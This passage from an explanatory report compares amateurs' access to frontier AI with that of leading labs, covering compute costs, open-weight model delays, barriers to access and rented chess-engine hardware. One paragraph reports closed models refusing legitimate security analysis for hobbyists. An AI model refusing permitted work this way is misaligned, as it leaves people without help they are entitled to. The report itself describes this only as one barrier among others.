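Leaders also pay high prices for computing at short notice. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, mainly because of expensive short-term computing. The company wants to replace this with cheaper long-term capacity, and has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. About $448 billion of that falls before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). An amateur can't get the discount that comes with a commitment of this size.

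Budgets can't grow at this rate forever. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing still goes to uses other than frontier AI, so the leading developers can grow for a while by taking a larger share. After that, the world would have to produce chips much faster, and companies' yearly investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion. Financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, however, according to a summary of an August 2026 case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the leaders' budgets stopped growing, a newcomer's wait would stop lengthening, but the existing ratio would remain.

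### Where the model fails

In the simple version of Pilz and colleagues' model, people can use only the AI models they train themselves. Most amateurs never train a large model. They pay for access to a leader's model or download one with released weights, which can cut the wait from years to months or remove it. The waiting-time formula therefore matters most to people who need to build their own system, perhaps because nobody has released a suitable one.

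*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that cheaper computing doesn't always raise the profits of small firms that pay to retrain an AI provider's model on their own data. In the model, a firm with little data saves little when retraining gets cheaper, and other market changes, including changes in prices, can cost it more than it saves.

The model also assumes that everyone has the same methods, though leading developers have become more secretive about theirs. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Some leading developers also design their own chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems doing more of the work of building their successors, so a company with better AI may improve its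 methods faster than outsiders can.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the MMLU-Pro scores and training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to measure how much methods differ. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same score. Within the same company, models near the top in efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Both gaps are larger than the 7.5-fold shared improvement in methods over the whole period.

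Secret methods mattered less at the frontier, where compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Compute for the best-scoring models had grown about 5,000-fold, far more than any company's advantage in efficiency. A newcomer who discovered a leader's methods would still be far behind. Good methods made more difference for smaller models. The compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small ones.

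Some methods may also work better for people with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that frontier developers have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers have gained efficiency at a rate closer to that of hardware progress. Suppose a new method makes a leader's training ten times as efficient but a newcomer's only twice as efficient. If the leader had 10,000 times the newcomer's effective computing before, it now has 50,000 times as much, even though both use the same published method and neither has changed its budget.

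*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. An amateur on a fixed budget would then gain nothing from new algorithms until hardware became cheaper. The 8,000-fold fall for small models suggests that the real situation is less extreme, but part of that fall may come from training on the output of larger models, which leaders had to build first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not test whether efficiency gains depend on scale because there were too few leading models of very different sizes.

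## How long do ordinary users wait for frontier abilities, and what keeps them out?

People who pay for a leading model through a subscription or an API can usually use it the day its developer releases it to the public. People who want a model they can download wait roughly three to seven months longer for the same ability. If the model has to fit on one gaming GPU, the wait is at least six to twelve months and may now be closer to two years. The best downloadable models are too large for most people to run cheaply, so many amateurs pay a company to run them.

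### Measuring the delay

The usual method compares two dates:

delay = date the open-weight model came out − date a public closed model first reached the same score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3, the delay had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

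The delay for open-weight models has gone up and down, with no steady trend in the following estimates. By Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 and Ergo was 175. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different Artificial Analysis index, finds a peak of almost 10 months around December 2024 and a low of 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI estimates an average delay of four months in early 2026, up from its October 2025 estimate of three.

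Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts the delay in months into a difference in ability, measured by the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed ones and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so at any given time the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks of less than eight hours. That is too generous if it counts a model that fails half the time as good enough, especially for amateurs who can't spot the failures.

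### Why test scores may understate the wait

The estimated delay for a single model can double when the test changes. One example is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Two government bodies tested it, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Test | Closed model with similar results | GLM-5.2's delay |
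|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all abilities | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two AISI results come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The short tasks test single skills, such as finding a flaw in a website, and AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. In the long test, a model has to break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because it has few networks of this kind, but the result fits the common complaint that cheaper models do well on short questions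 and go wrong partway through long jobs.

In October, Epoch AI found a similar delay in hacking ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (released in March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (released in April, 162) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The delay was therefore six to seven months. The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may mean little.

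A short delay can also come with a large gap in ability if closed models have just improved a lot. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. But Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% in a UK–US test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. In April, AISI had seen some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded, from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

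Developers can make the delay look shorter by training their models to do well on popular tests, but this is harder with new or unusual ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on one such test, which asks models to reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch AI also gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

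Some developers hold back abilities. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the model's skill at writing working attacks on software and reduced it before releasing the weights. People who need this skill for legitimate security work could therefore wait longer than you would expect from K3.1 Pro's overall score.

All these figures start from the day a closed model became public. As Raschka notes, its developer may have had a model that good for some time before release, so the delay behind the laboratories may be longer by an unknown amount.

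### Models that fit on one gaming GPU

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far behind the frontier people would be if they ran models only on a top gaming card, such as an RTX 5090 costing under $2,500. It fitted one trend line to the scores of the best small open-weight models and another to those of the best models overall, then measured the average time between the lines. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, and 12.4 in a ranking based on which answers users prefer. Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests. Users' preferences are harder to train for than a fixed set of questions, so the 12-month figure may be the most realistic.

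To decide which models would fit, Epoch AI added up three uses of the card's memory:

memory needed = parameters + cache + overhead

Developers usually store parameters as 16-bit numbers, but users can round them to about 4 bits, with some loss of quality. Each parameter then takes about 0.54 bytes, including some extra data needed for the rounding. The cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far, takes about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens, and overhead takes about 2 GB. A 40-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 31 GB, which just fits in the RTX 5090's 32 GB.

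Reasoning models often write much more than 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI calculates that 20,000 tokens would need a cache of about 16 GB. That leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters on the same card, so someone with long, difficult problems has to use a weaker model than the estimate assumes.

The delay may have grown since 2025. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer, a conference series for software developers, Ahmad Osman predicted that one RTX 5090 graphics card would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. Closed models reached that level between November 2025 and March 2026, depending on the test, so the total delay would be around 20 to 25 months. Osman calls the prediction conservative, but it is only one person's guess. Still, a longer delay than before is plausible, because open-weight models have grown to a trillion parameters or more while the card still has 32 GB of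 memory.

### What it costs to run a large downloaded model

Downloading an open-weight model usually costs nothing, but the renter needs enough GPU memory to hold it. For a model with a trillion parameters, at 4 bits each:

10^12 parameters × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB

An H100 has 80 GB of memory. Seven could hold the parameters, but at Epoch AI's more realistic figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter, only 20 GB would be left for everything else. The practical minimum is eight, the number in a standard server. At October's price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, eight cost about $22 an hour, or almost $16,000 for a month of continuous use.

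Most models of this size are mixtures of experts. Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only about 55 billion for each token. This cuts calculation by a factor of 20 but doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may need a different set of parameters. Users can keep some of the parameters in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper, but the model then runs far more slowly.

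Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* is larger still. It is listed at 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits each. Running it requires three servers with 24 H100s in total, which rent for about $66 an hour. Even at 10 gigabits a second, copying the model onto the servers would take 19 minutes, or about $20 of rental time, as much as a month's chatbot subscription.

Moonshot also sells access to the model through an API, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A request in which the model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs 4 cents. A user would have to send about 1,640 of these requests an hour, or one every 2.2 seconds, to get the same price from the rented servers. Someone who sends 20 requests in an hour pays 80 cents through the API and $66 by renting.

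The API is cheaper because many customers share the machines, and a provider with customers around the world can keep the machines in use while some customers sleep. Renting a machine makes sense for people who have a huge batch of documents to process, want to retrain the model, or can't let another company see their data.

Buying a machine has the same problem. The AI Bench, an anonymous hardware site, calculates that an $8,500 home computer would take about 42 months to pay for itself compared with a $200-a-month Claude subscription. That is just one price divided by the other, so including electricity would make the wait longer. The computer also runs a much smaller model, with 122 billion parameters, so it isn't really a substitute.

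For most amateurs, the main benefit of open weights is competition between hosts, which keeps prices low. AISI compared what its tests would cost at the developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. V4-Pro came out about five months after Opus 4.5, so an amateur who could wait that long paid about 2% as much for these tasks.

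### Barriers other than price

Developers often give a new model to selected partners before they sell it to everyone. Google DeepMind, for example, let partners use Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, and released it to the public 13 days later. A wait like this is trivial for a hobbyist but can matter in a competition or when the model is good at finding security flaws that others could exploit.

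Governments have also begun to affect who gets access, and paying doesn't get users around their restrictions. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework for the US government to examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

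People who had already downloaded an open-weight model would not have lost it in the same way, because nobody can withdraw a copy on someone else's computer. That June, Uren (2026) argued that open-weight models had come close enough to the frontier to make the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. The hacking results above suggest that this was an overstatement, since a restriction can still delay access to frontier abilities by several months.

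Access can also depend on where a customer lives or who owns the customer's company. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned by businesses in China and other countries it doesn't serve, even if those companies operate elsewhere. Open-weight models are easier to get across borders, but users still need enough hardware of their own or a host that will take them as customers.

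A provider can also run out of machines. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. More often, providers limit how much each subscriber can use. Anthropic's $200 plan, Max 20x, allows about 20 times as much use as its basic paid plan. Long agent jobs use up these allowances much faster than ordinary conversation does.

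Safeguards sometimes also block legitimate work. A closed model may refuse to analyse an attack for a hobbyist who studies computer security. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit. The lack of refusals removes a barrier for both hobbyists and criminals.

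Skill may be the hardest of these barriers to measure. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Even the best models fell short on tasks that needed broader judgment, such as designing a useful experiment or interpreting the results. A researcher can supply that judgment by choosing the experiment, checking the output and having the model fix its mistakes. A beginner who pays for the same model may accept a wrong answer because it looks professional. Cheaper computing doesn't help much with this, although it lets a beginner afford to ask again and compare the answers.

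### What $20, $300 and a laboratory's budget buy

A subscription doesn't convert directly into a number of requests, but API and rental prices show roughly what the same money buys at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The short requests below are the same size as before. The long runs are AISI's simulated attacks, which use up to 100 million tokens each.

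| What the money buys | $20 a month | $300 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests to Claude Opus 5.5 | 250 | 3,750 |
| Short requests to Kimi K3.1 Pro | 500 | 7,500 |
| Long runs with Claude Opus 4.6, at $85 each | 0 | 3 |
| Long runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 each | 16 | 252 |
| Time on eight rented H100s | 55 minutes | 13.7 hours |

Someone who asks a few questions a day can use one of the best public models for $20 and would gain little by spending $300. The extra money matters more for agents, because a programmer who leaves a model working for hours can spend $20 on part of one job. The cheaper model makes long runs affordable, but it didn't get as far in AISI's simulated network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even at its release. Running the cheaper model 16 times may not make up for that if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

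Even an amateur who spends $300 a month can't explore a hard problem the way a laboratory can. A laboratory can start a thousand long runs with different instructions, keep the best result and use what it learned to start a thousand more. A thousand runs at $85 each would cost the amateur $85,000. Anthropic spent about $76,000 a minute on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and it doesn't pay list prices for its own models.

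Laboratory staff can also use models that nobody outside can buy, run them without the usage limits that subscribers face, and retrain them for a particular job. It is unclear how much better those private models are, because companies rarely say when a model was first ready for internal use.

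## Does renting more hardware win at chess?

Renting more hardware makes chess analysis faster, but it rarely wins games against opponents who also use engines. Almost every game between well-equipped players is now a draw, even when one side has far more computing power. For a few dollars an hour, an amateur can rent about as much speed as a leading grandmaster got from a Russian supercomputer in 2021.

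### What an hour of chess analysis costs

The two main companies that rent out chess engines are ChessBase, whose database program most professionals use, and Chessify. The table compares some of their servers with an ordinary computer running Stockfish. The price per billion positions is the hourly price divided by the number of billions of positions the engine examines in an hour.

| Hardware | Million positions per second | Price per hour | Price per billion positions |
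|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop or PC | 5 | About 1 cent | 0.06 cents |
| ChessBase "Medium" | 15 | $1.02 | 1.9 cents |
| ChessBase "Large" | 37.5 | $2.22 | 1.6 cents |
| ChessBase "Gargantuan" | 104.6 | $5.58 | 1.5 cents |
| ChessBase "Gigantic" | 208.7 | $9.36 | 1.2 cents |
| Chessify's fastest server | 1,000 | $40 | 1.1 cents |

The ChessBase figures come from *Supercomputer on Demand*, which gives prices in "ducats" worth 10 cents each. It doesn't name the currency, but ChessBase is a German company, so these may be euro cents. If so, the dollar prices are somewhat higher. The speeds are medians from customers' own analysis with Stockfish 18.

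The laptop's speed and the $40 come from Chessify's *Why the Cloud Servers for Chess Engines Worth it* (2021), which Chessify has since updated. The company offers about 500 hours on its fastest server for $20,000 a year, so someone who wants a single hour may pay more. The laptop's cost covers only electricity, assuming it draws 50 watts and a kilowatt-hour costs 20 cents.

For anyone who already owns a laptop, it is by far the cheapest way to examine a billion positions, so a renter is paying to save time. A laptop running for ten hours overnight examines 180 billion positions. ChessBase's fastest server does the same work in about 14 minutes, for $2.24.

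Regular users can pay less. Chessify sells a $34.99 plan with unlimited analysis at up to 100 million positions a second. If that price is monthly, as it seems to be, anyone who uses the plan for more than about six hours a month pays less than they would for ChessBase's server of similar speed. Buying equally fast hardware makes sense only for very heavy users. Chessify says a home server that examines a billion positions a second costs about $200,000, which would pay for 5,000 hours of rental. But elsewhere in the same article, it says a $200,000 server reaches only half that speed.

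Sellers can exaggerate speeds, so independent tests are useful. In the forum discussion *Chessify 1 BN/S server* (Uski, 2022), a user who rented the fastest server measured between 600 million and 1.3 billion positions a second, depending on the position. The average was about 800 million, ten times the speed of the user's own high-end workstation. The user needed four attempts and about 15 minutes to get the server. Chessify still advertises speeds of up to a billion positions a second in *Powerful Cloud Platform for Chess Training*.

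### A supercomputer for one grandmaster

In April 2021, the Russian grandmaster Ian Nepomniachtchi won the Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion. Skoltech (2021), a technology university near Moscow, then announced that he had prepared with its supercomputer, Zhores. His team had approached the university several months earlier. Skoltech researchers helped adapt several chess engines to run on Zhores, and the team could use it at any hour. According to Skoltech, the machine evaluated "tens of millions of positions per second".

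An amateur can now easily rent that speed. ChessBase's "Large" server examines 37.5 million positions a second for $2.22 an hour, and its "Gargantuan" server examines at least 100 million for $5.58 an hour. The comparison is rough because positions per second is a poor measure across different engines. If Nepomniachtchi's team mainly used engines with large neural networks, the Skoltech figure of "tens of millions" understates the power of Zhores.

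Constant access is harder for an amateur to afford. Three months of continuous use would cost about $4,800 on the "Large" server and $12,000 on the "Gargantuan". Nepomniachtchi also had a team to choose which positions to study and someone at the university to keep the system running.

The complaint about fairness was less about the computers' speed than about who was helping Nepomniachtchi. Arkady Dvorkovich was president of FIDE, the international chess federation, which runs the Candidates. He also chaired the Skolkovo Foundation, which manages the technology centre that Skoltech belongs to, and he publicly welcomed the role of Skoltech's computers in the victory. Chessdom's *Nepo used a super-computer to prepare for Candidates?!* (2022) reports that the grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen wanted FIDE's leaders to declare any help they gave to a player in the next Candidates. Nielsen coached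 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, so he wasn't neutral, but Dvorkovich did have a conflict of interest. Dvorkovich gave up the Skolkovo post in March 2022, before the next Candidates began.

Nobody can tell how much Zhores helped. Nepomniachtchi won the Candidates but lost the title match to Carlsen 7½–3½, partly through simple mistakes at the board that no computer could have prevented. His opponents had strong computers too. Several top grandmasters now promote Chessify, so an amateur can rent from the same company they do.

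### Why ten times the speed adds so little strength

An engine looks ahead by examining possible moves, replies to those moves, and so on. The number of positions grows by some factor b with each further move by either side, so extra speed adds depth only slowly:

extra depth = ln(increase in speed) ÷ ln(b)

Suppose the engine skips most bad moves, so its effective branching factor, b, is 2. Doubling its speed lets it see one move further, and making it ten times as fast adds just over three. Extra depth also helps less as the engine improves, because it has fewer mistakes left to avoid.

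How much playing strength this adds depends on the engine and the length of the game. In the tests of old engines described earlier, Stockfish 3 gained about 63 Elo points per doubling of computation, though those games were very short. In the forum discussion about Chessify's server, Uski suggested that ten times the speed is now worth 10 points at most. The user who had tested the server had assumed 10 points per doubling, or 30 to 40 in total. These are opinions, but the table shows what each would mean for a player with a tenfold advantage in speed:

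| Basis | Elo gain from ten times the speed | Expected score | Extra wins over losses in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uski's maximum | 10 | 51.4% | 3 |
| Upper end of the other user's assumption | 40 | 55.7% | 11 |
| Stockfish 3 in very fast games | About 210 | 77% | 54 |

The tester objected that, by Uski's rule, an engine a million times as fast would gain only 60 points. That sounds absurd, but it could be true if chess is a draw with good play and the slower engine already plays well enough to hold it. Draws limit how large a rating advantage can be. If a fraction D of games are draws and the stronger player wins all the others, then:

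highest possible score = 1 − D ÷ 2

If 98% of games are draws, a player who wins all the others scores 0.51 per game on average. That corresponds to a lead of only 7 Elo points, so even an infinitely fast computer could not gain the 40 points.

The 2023 World Computer Chess Championship, which allowed any hardware, fits this explanation. *The future of computer chess tournaments* reports that a program called Jonny ran on a cluster of 100 processors with 32 cores each. Arasan had the weakest hardware in the event, a single 32-core processor. Some opponents beat Arasan, but Jonny drew every game, including those against Arasan. Jonny's operator had given it only well-known openings, which tend to lead to equal positions. One small tournament can't show how much each doubling of speed helps, but it shows how little a hundredfold advantage in cores can achieve if the opening leaves nothing to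 exploit.

Software made a much clearer difference in the previous year's championship. The Baron, the only program that had not switched to a neural network, lost all its games in the event with unrestricted hardware.

### A world championship with almost no wins

Correspondence chess is the best test of whether computing power helps people win, because players have days to think about each move and may use engines. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs the main events on its website. Under ICCF (2026) rules, players in a rated online event get at least 150 days for 50 moves. Each player usually plays everyone else in the tournament at the same time.

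Jon Edwards, an American chess teacher and author, won the 32nd world championship, whose final ran from 2020 to 2022. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) describes using two servers "capable of evaluating nearly 100 million positions a second". One machine wasn't enough for 16 simultaneous games, and he wanted a spare in case of failure. Both had enough memory for large endgame tablebases, which list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left. He also recommends a generator, because a power cut can ruin an analysis that has been running for days.

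In one important game, Edwards analysed each move for five days or more. A laptop that searches 5 million positions a second would need 100 days to match one of those five-day runs. At ChessBase's current price for a server about as fast as his, a five-day run would cost $670, and two years of continuous use about $98,000. Rental is therefore a poor choice for someone who competes at this level, though it suits an amateur who occasionally wants a quick answer.

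The human work was just as demanding. Edwards spent more than a decade qualifying for the final. Before it began, he searched his opponents' earlier games for openings they had handled badly. He looked for positions with fixed pawn structures, where he could manoeuvre slowly and wait for a mistake. He advises anyone with similar ambitions to retire first, because the work leaves no time for a job.

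All this produced two wins and 14 draws. The 17 finalists played 136 games. The last-placed player lost 13 of his 16 games despite having the fourth-highest rating in the tournament, so something other than weak play or slow hardware may have gone wrong. Only four of the other 120 games had a winner.

Edwards finished level on 9 points with Michel Lecroq of France, Sergey Osipov of Russia and Horacio Neto of Portugal. All four had beaten the last-placed player and one other opponent. The tiebreak, called Sonneborn-Berger, adds up the final scores of the opponents a player has beaten and half the scores of those he has drawn with. Edwards had 68.25 and the others had 68. The difference arose because the other opponent he had beaten finished with 8 points, while theirs finished with 7½.

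One of Edwards's two wins also came from a clerical error, according to his second account, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). Better hardware may have helped him avoid losing, but the result is poor evidence that it helped him win.

No game in the next final was won through normal play. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and ten wins. The wins were all awarded because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov had died during the event. Ten players shared the title. The ICCF has since changed its rules so that adjudicators decide the unfinished games in most such cases.

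The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players because the ICCF couldn't find 17 qualified players willing to take part. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games, all of them draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Entries for the championship's preliminary stage rose by almost 23% in 2026, so interest hasn't collapsed at lower levels.

In the 1960s, Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence chess championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the next player. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the draw rate in many tournaments today at about 98%. At that rate, a typical player has a 72% chance of drawing all 16 games in a final.

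Nearly everyone in these finals has strong hardware, so the high draw rate doesn't show whether a strong player could manage with a laptop. Edwards dismisses that idea as a fantasy and challenges anyone who believes it to try. But in his second account, he attributes the draws partly to "affordable access to powerful desktop setups", which suggests that many opponents drew without a server like his.

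### Did sanctions hold Russian players back?

Edwards claims that sanctions have left Russian players unable to get powerful computers. He considers this the main reason their team had just finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Chess Olympiad, and part of the reason he beat the Russian champion, Evgeny Lobanov. If he is right, access to hardware still decides results at the top.

The game against Lobanov doesn't support him. It began in 2017, five years before the broad export controls that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Edwards's own notes give another explanation. He had prepared a new 12th move before the game, which engines rated poorly because it seemed to lose a knight. Days of analysis didn't change that evaluation, and it improved only when he had the engines analyse a position several moves later. A faster computer might not have saved Lobanov, because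 someone had to direct the engine to the right position.

Individual results in the world finals also count against the claim. Three players listed under Russia's federation code played in the 32nd final. They scored 9, 8½ and 8 points without losing a game, and one of them, Osipov, tied with Edwards for first place. Much of that final was played before the 2022 sanctions, but the next one began in November 2022, and three of the ten players who shared its title were Russian.

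This evidence doesn't prove that sanctions had no effect. The Russian finalists may have bought their machines earlier, and in a tournament where almost everyone draws, weaker hardware may not affect the score. The poor Olympiad result fits Edwards's theory, but he doesn't compare the Russian team's hardware or line-up with those of earlier years, and a team can do badly for other reasons, such as stronger players dropping out. His claim could be right about some players, but there is little reason to accept it as the main explanation.

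### What a person can still add

The best-known success for amateurs with computers came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to teams with any mix of people and computers. Several teams included grandmasters. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using ordinary computers. Garry Kasparov later argued that their skill in directing the chess engines had made up for their opponents' better understanding of chess and, in some cases, faster hardware.

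That was possible partly because the engines of 2005 still made many mistakes, and a person who knew which program to trust in which kind of position could correct some of them. Luck may also have played a part, since this was one tournament with a limited number of games.

One of Edwards's older wins, against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, shows this kind of guidance. A specialist book recommended castling in the position he reached. Engines of the time also recommended it, because it left White a pawn ahead. But each side would have had a queen and a bishop, with the bishops on opposite colours, and Black could have blocked the extra pawn and drawn. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different ending, which he won. The engines couldn't search far enough ahead to distinguish the two endings.

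Edwards's game against Osipov in the 32nd final is a better test because both players had modern engines. Edwards wanted to force one of Black's pawns forward, square by square, until he could break through on the other side of the board. His engine didn't help him much in choosing a plan because it often gave a dozen or more moves the same evaluation. It took him 37 moves to force the pawn to the square he wanted. The next advance would have taken more than 50, and a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so he tried something else. The game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

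Edwards draws different conclusions in his two accounts. In the magazine article, he maintains that a person who understands the computer's weaknesses can beat it. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he says his earlier wins came before neural-network engines and that slow manoeuvring is perhaps the main hope left for humans. The later finals support this more pessimistic view. If human guidance regularly produced winning positions, at least a few players should have won games in the 33rd final or the completed part of the 34th.

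Guidance may still help a player avoid trouble. Edwards describes three games in the final in which he played Black and the engine easily found a draw, because his opponents had chosen openings that led to one. He had made this easier by choosing defences he knew well. An amateur who copied that approach might draw with much stronger players, but would still need to know when to doubt the engine.

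### Who may use an engine, and how to count a draw

Ordinary chess bans computer help during a game but allows any amount of it beforehand, which is why Nepomniachtchi could use Zhores. Rented hardware can help a professional find a surprising opening move, but the player has to remember the analysis and then continue without help. Most amateurs gain less because their opponents soon play something they haven't prepared for.

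Cheap rental has made little difference to cheating, since a free engine on a phone is already far stronger than any human. Tournament organisers restrict phones and may search players. They can also compare a player's moves with an engine's choices, using statistical methods such as one developed by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. These methods estimate how often an honest player of the same rating would agree with the engine.

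Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose honest players of a certain rating choose the engine's favourite move half the time. Over 200 moves, they would match it about 100 times, with a standard deviation of 7:

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7

A player who matches the engine's choice 125 times is about 3.5 standard deviations above average, which would happen by luck about once in 5,000 cases. But if an organiser checks 50,000 honest players, about ten will have a result this extreme. Some positions have only one sensible move, so the test has to allow for how difficult the positions are. The test also works less well against someone who cheats on only one or two important moves.

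Organisers of correspondence chess can't search players' homes for engines. According to a notice printed with Edwards's article, the Correspondence Chess League of America offers both events that allow engines and engine-free events, which it monitors statistically. Since January 2026, the ICCF's rules have stated explicitly that rated events must allow computers. Its Rules Committee discussed a separate division without engines, but the ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director* lists the idea among those that did not win majority support.

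Engine championships can control hardware more directly, because the organisers can provide the machines. In the 2023 software championship, every program ran on the same kind of 8-core computer with a basic graphics card. This didn't suit every program equally. Stoofvlees, which normally relied on powerful graphics cards, lost both its games to Fritz, the eventual winner, while every other game was a draw.

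Organisers can get more decisive games by choosing openings that give one side an advantage. In the play-off of the 2023 speed championship, each pair of programs played the same position twice, once with each colour, and four of the 12 games had a winner. A recent ICCF event also uses preset openings. In the forum discussion *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), one participant welcomes a tournament in which "99% of the games will not be draws". But having more decisive games doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell which player is better. If an opening is so one-sided that White always wins, two opponents who each play White once will finish level.

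Another solution is to separate players who have the same score. The ICCF normally looks first at the number of wins and then at Sonneborn-Berger scores, but neither helps much when everyone draws every game. Organisers may now apply a "prediction criterion" before these. During an agreed part of the game, each player sends the actual move along with at least one conditional move, which is a reply to a move the opponent might play next. A correct prediction earns a point. If the game is drawn, the player with more of these points wins the tiebreak for that game, and Black wins it if they are equal. BdF's *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband*, the German federation's news page, announced an open tournament with this system in October 2025.

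The retired physicist Venceslav Rutar has proposed a bigger change, which would score different kinds of draw differently. A win would score 5–0. A draw in which one side has more material left would score 3–1. A draw with equal material, or any draw before move 31, would score 2–2. For example, a player with a rook against a knight usually can't force a win but would still get 3 points.

Nickel organised the first test of this system in high-level correspondence chess. The tournament, with 13 players and 78 games, began in November 2025. Rutar's points only break ties between players with equal ordinary scores. The ICCF hasn't added the system to its general tiebreak rules.

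Rutar expects the change to discourage White from choosing lifeless openings. A reader of Nickel's article objects that the player with more material doesn't always have the better position, and that players will stop making sacrifices. Both could be right. The change might also make hardware more valuable again, because a faster computer that can't turn a drawn position into a win may still find a way to finish a pawn ahead.

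## What can amateurs achieve against top systems in other fields?

Amateurs have sometimes matched or beaten top systems by pooling donated computers to build a rival or by finding a weakness in the leading system. Others have used the leading system on problems that few people were working on. That approach produced the most results in 2026, partly because it takes the least money and skill.

### Volunteers who pool their computers

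Gary Linscott, an American programmer, started two of the best-known volunteer projects. In 2013, he set up Fishtest, a network of donated computers that tests proposed changes to Stockfish. In 2018, he started Leela Chess Zero, an open version of DeepMind's AlphaZero.

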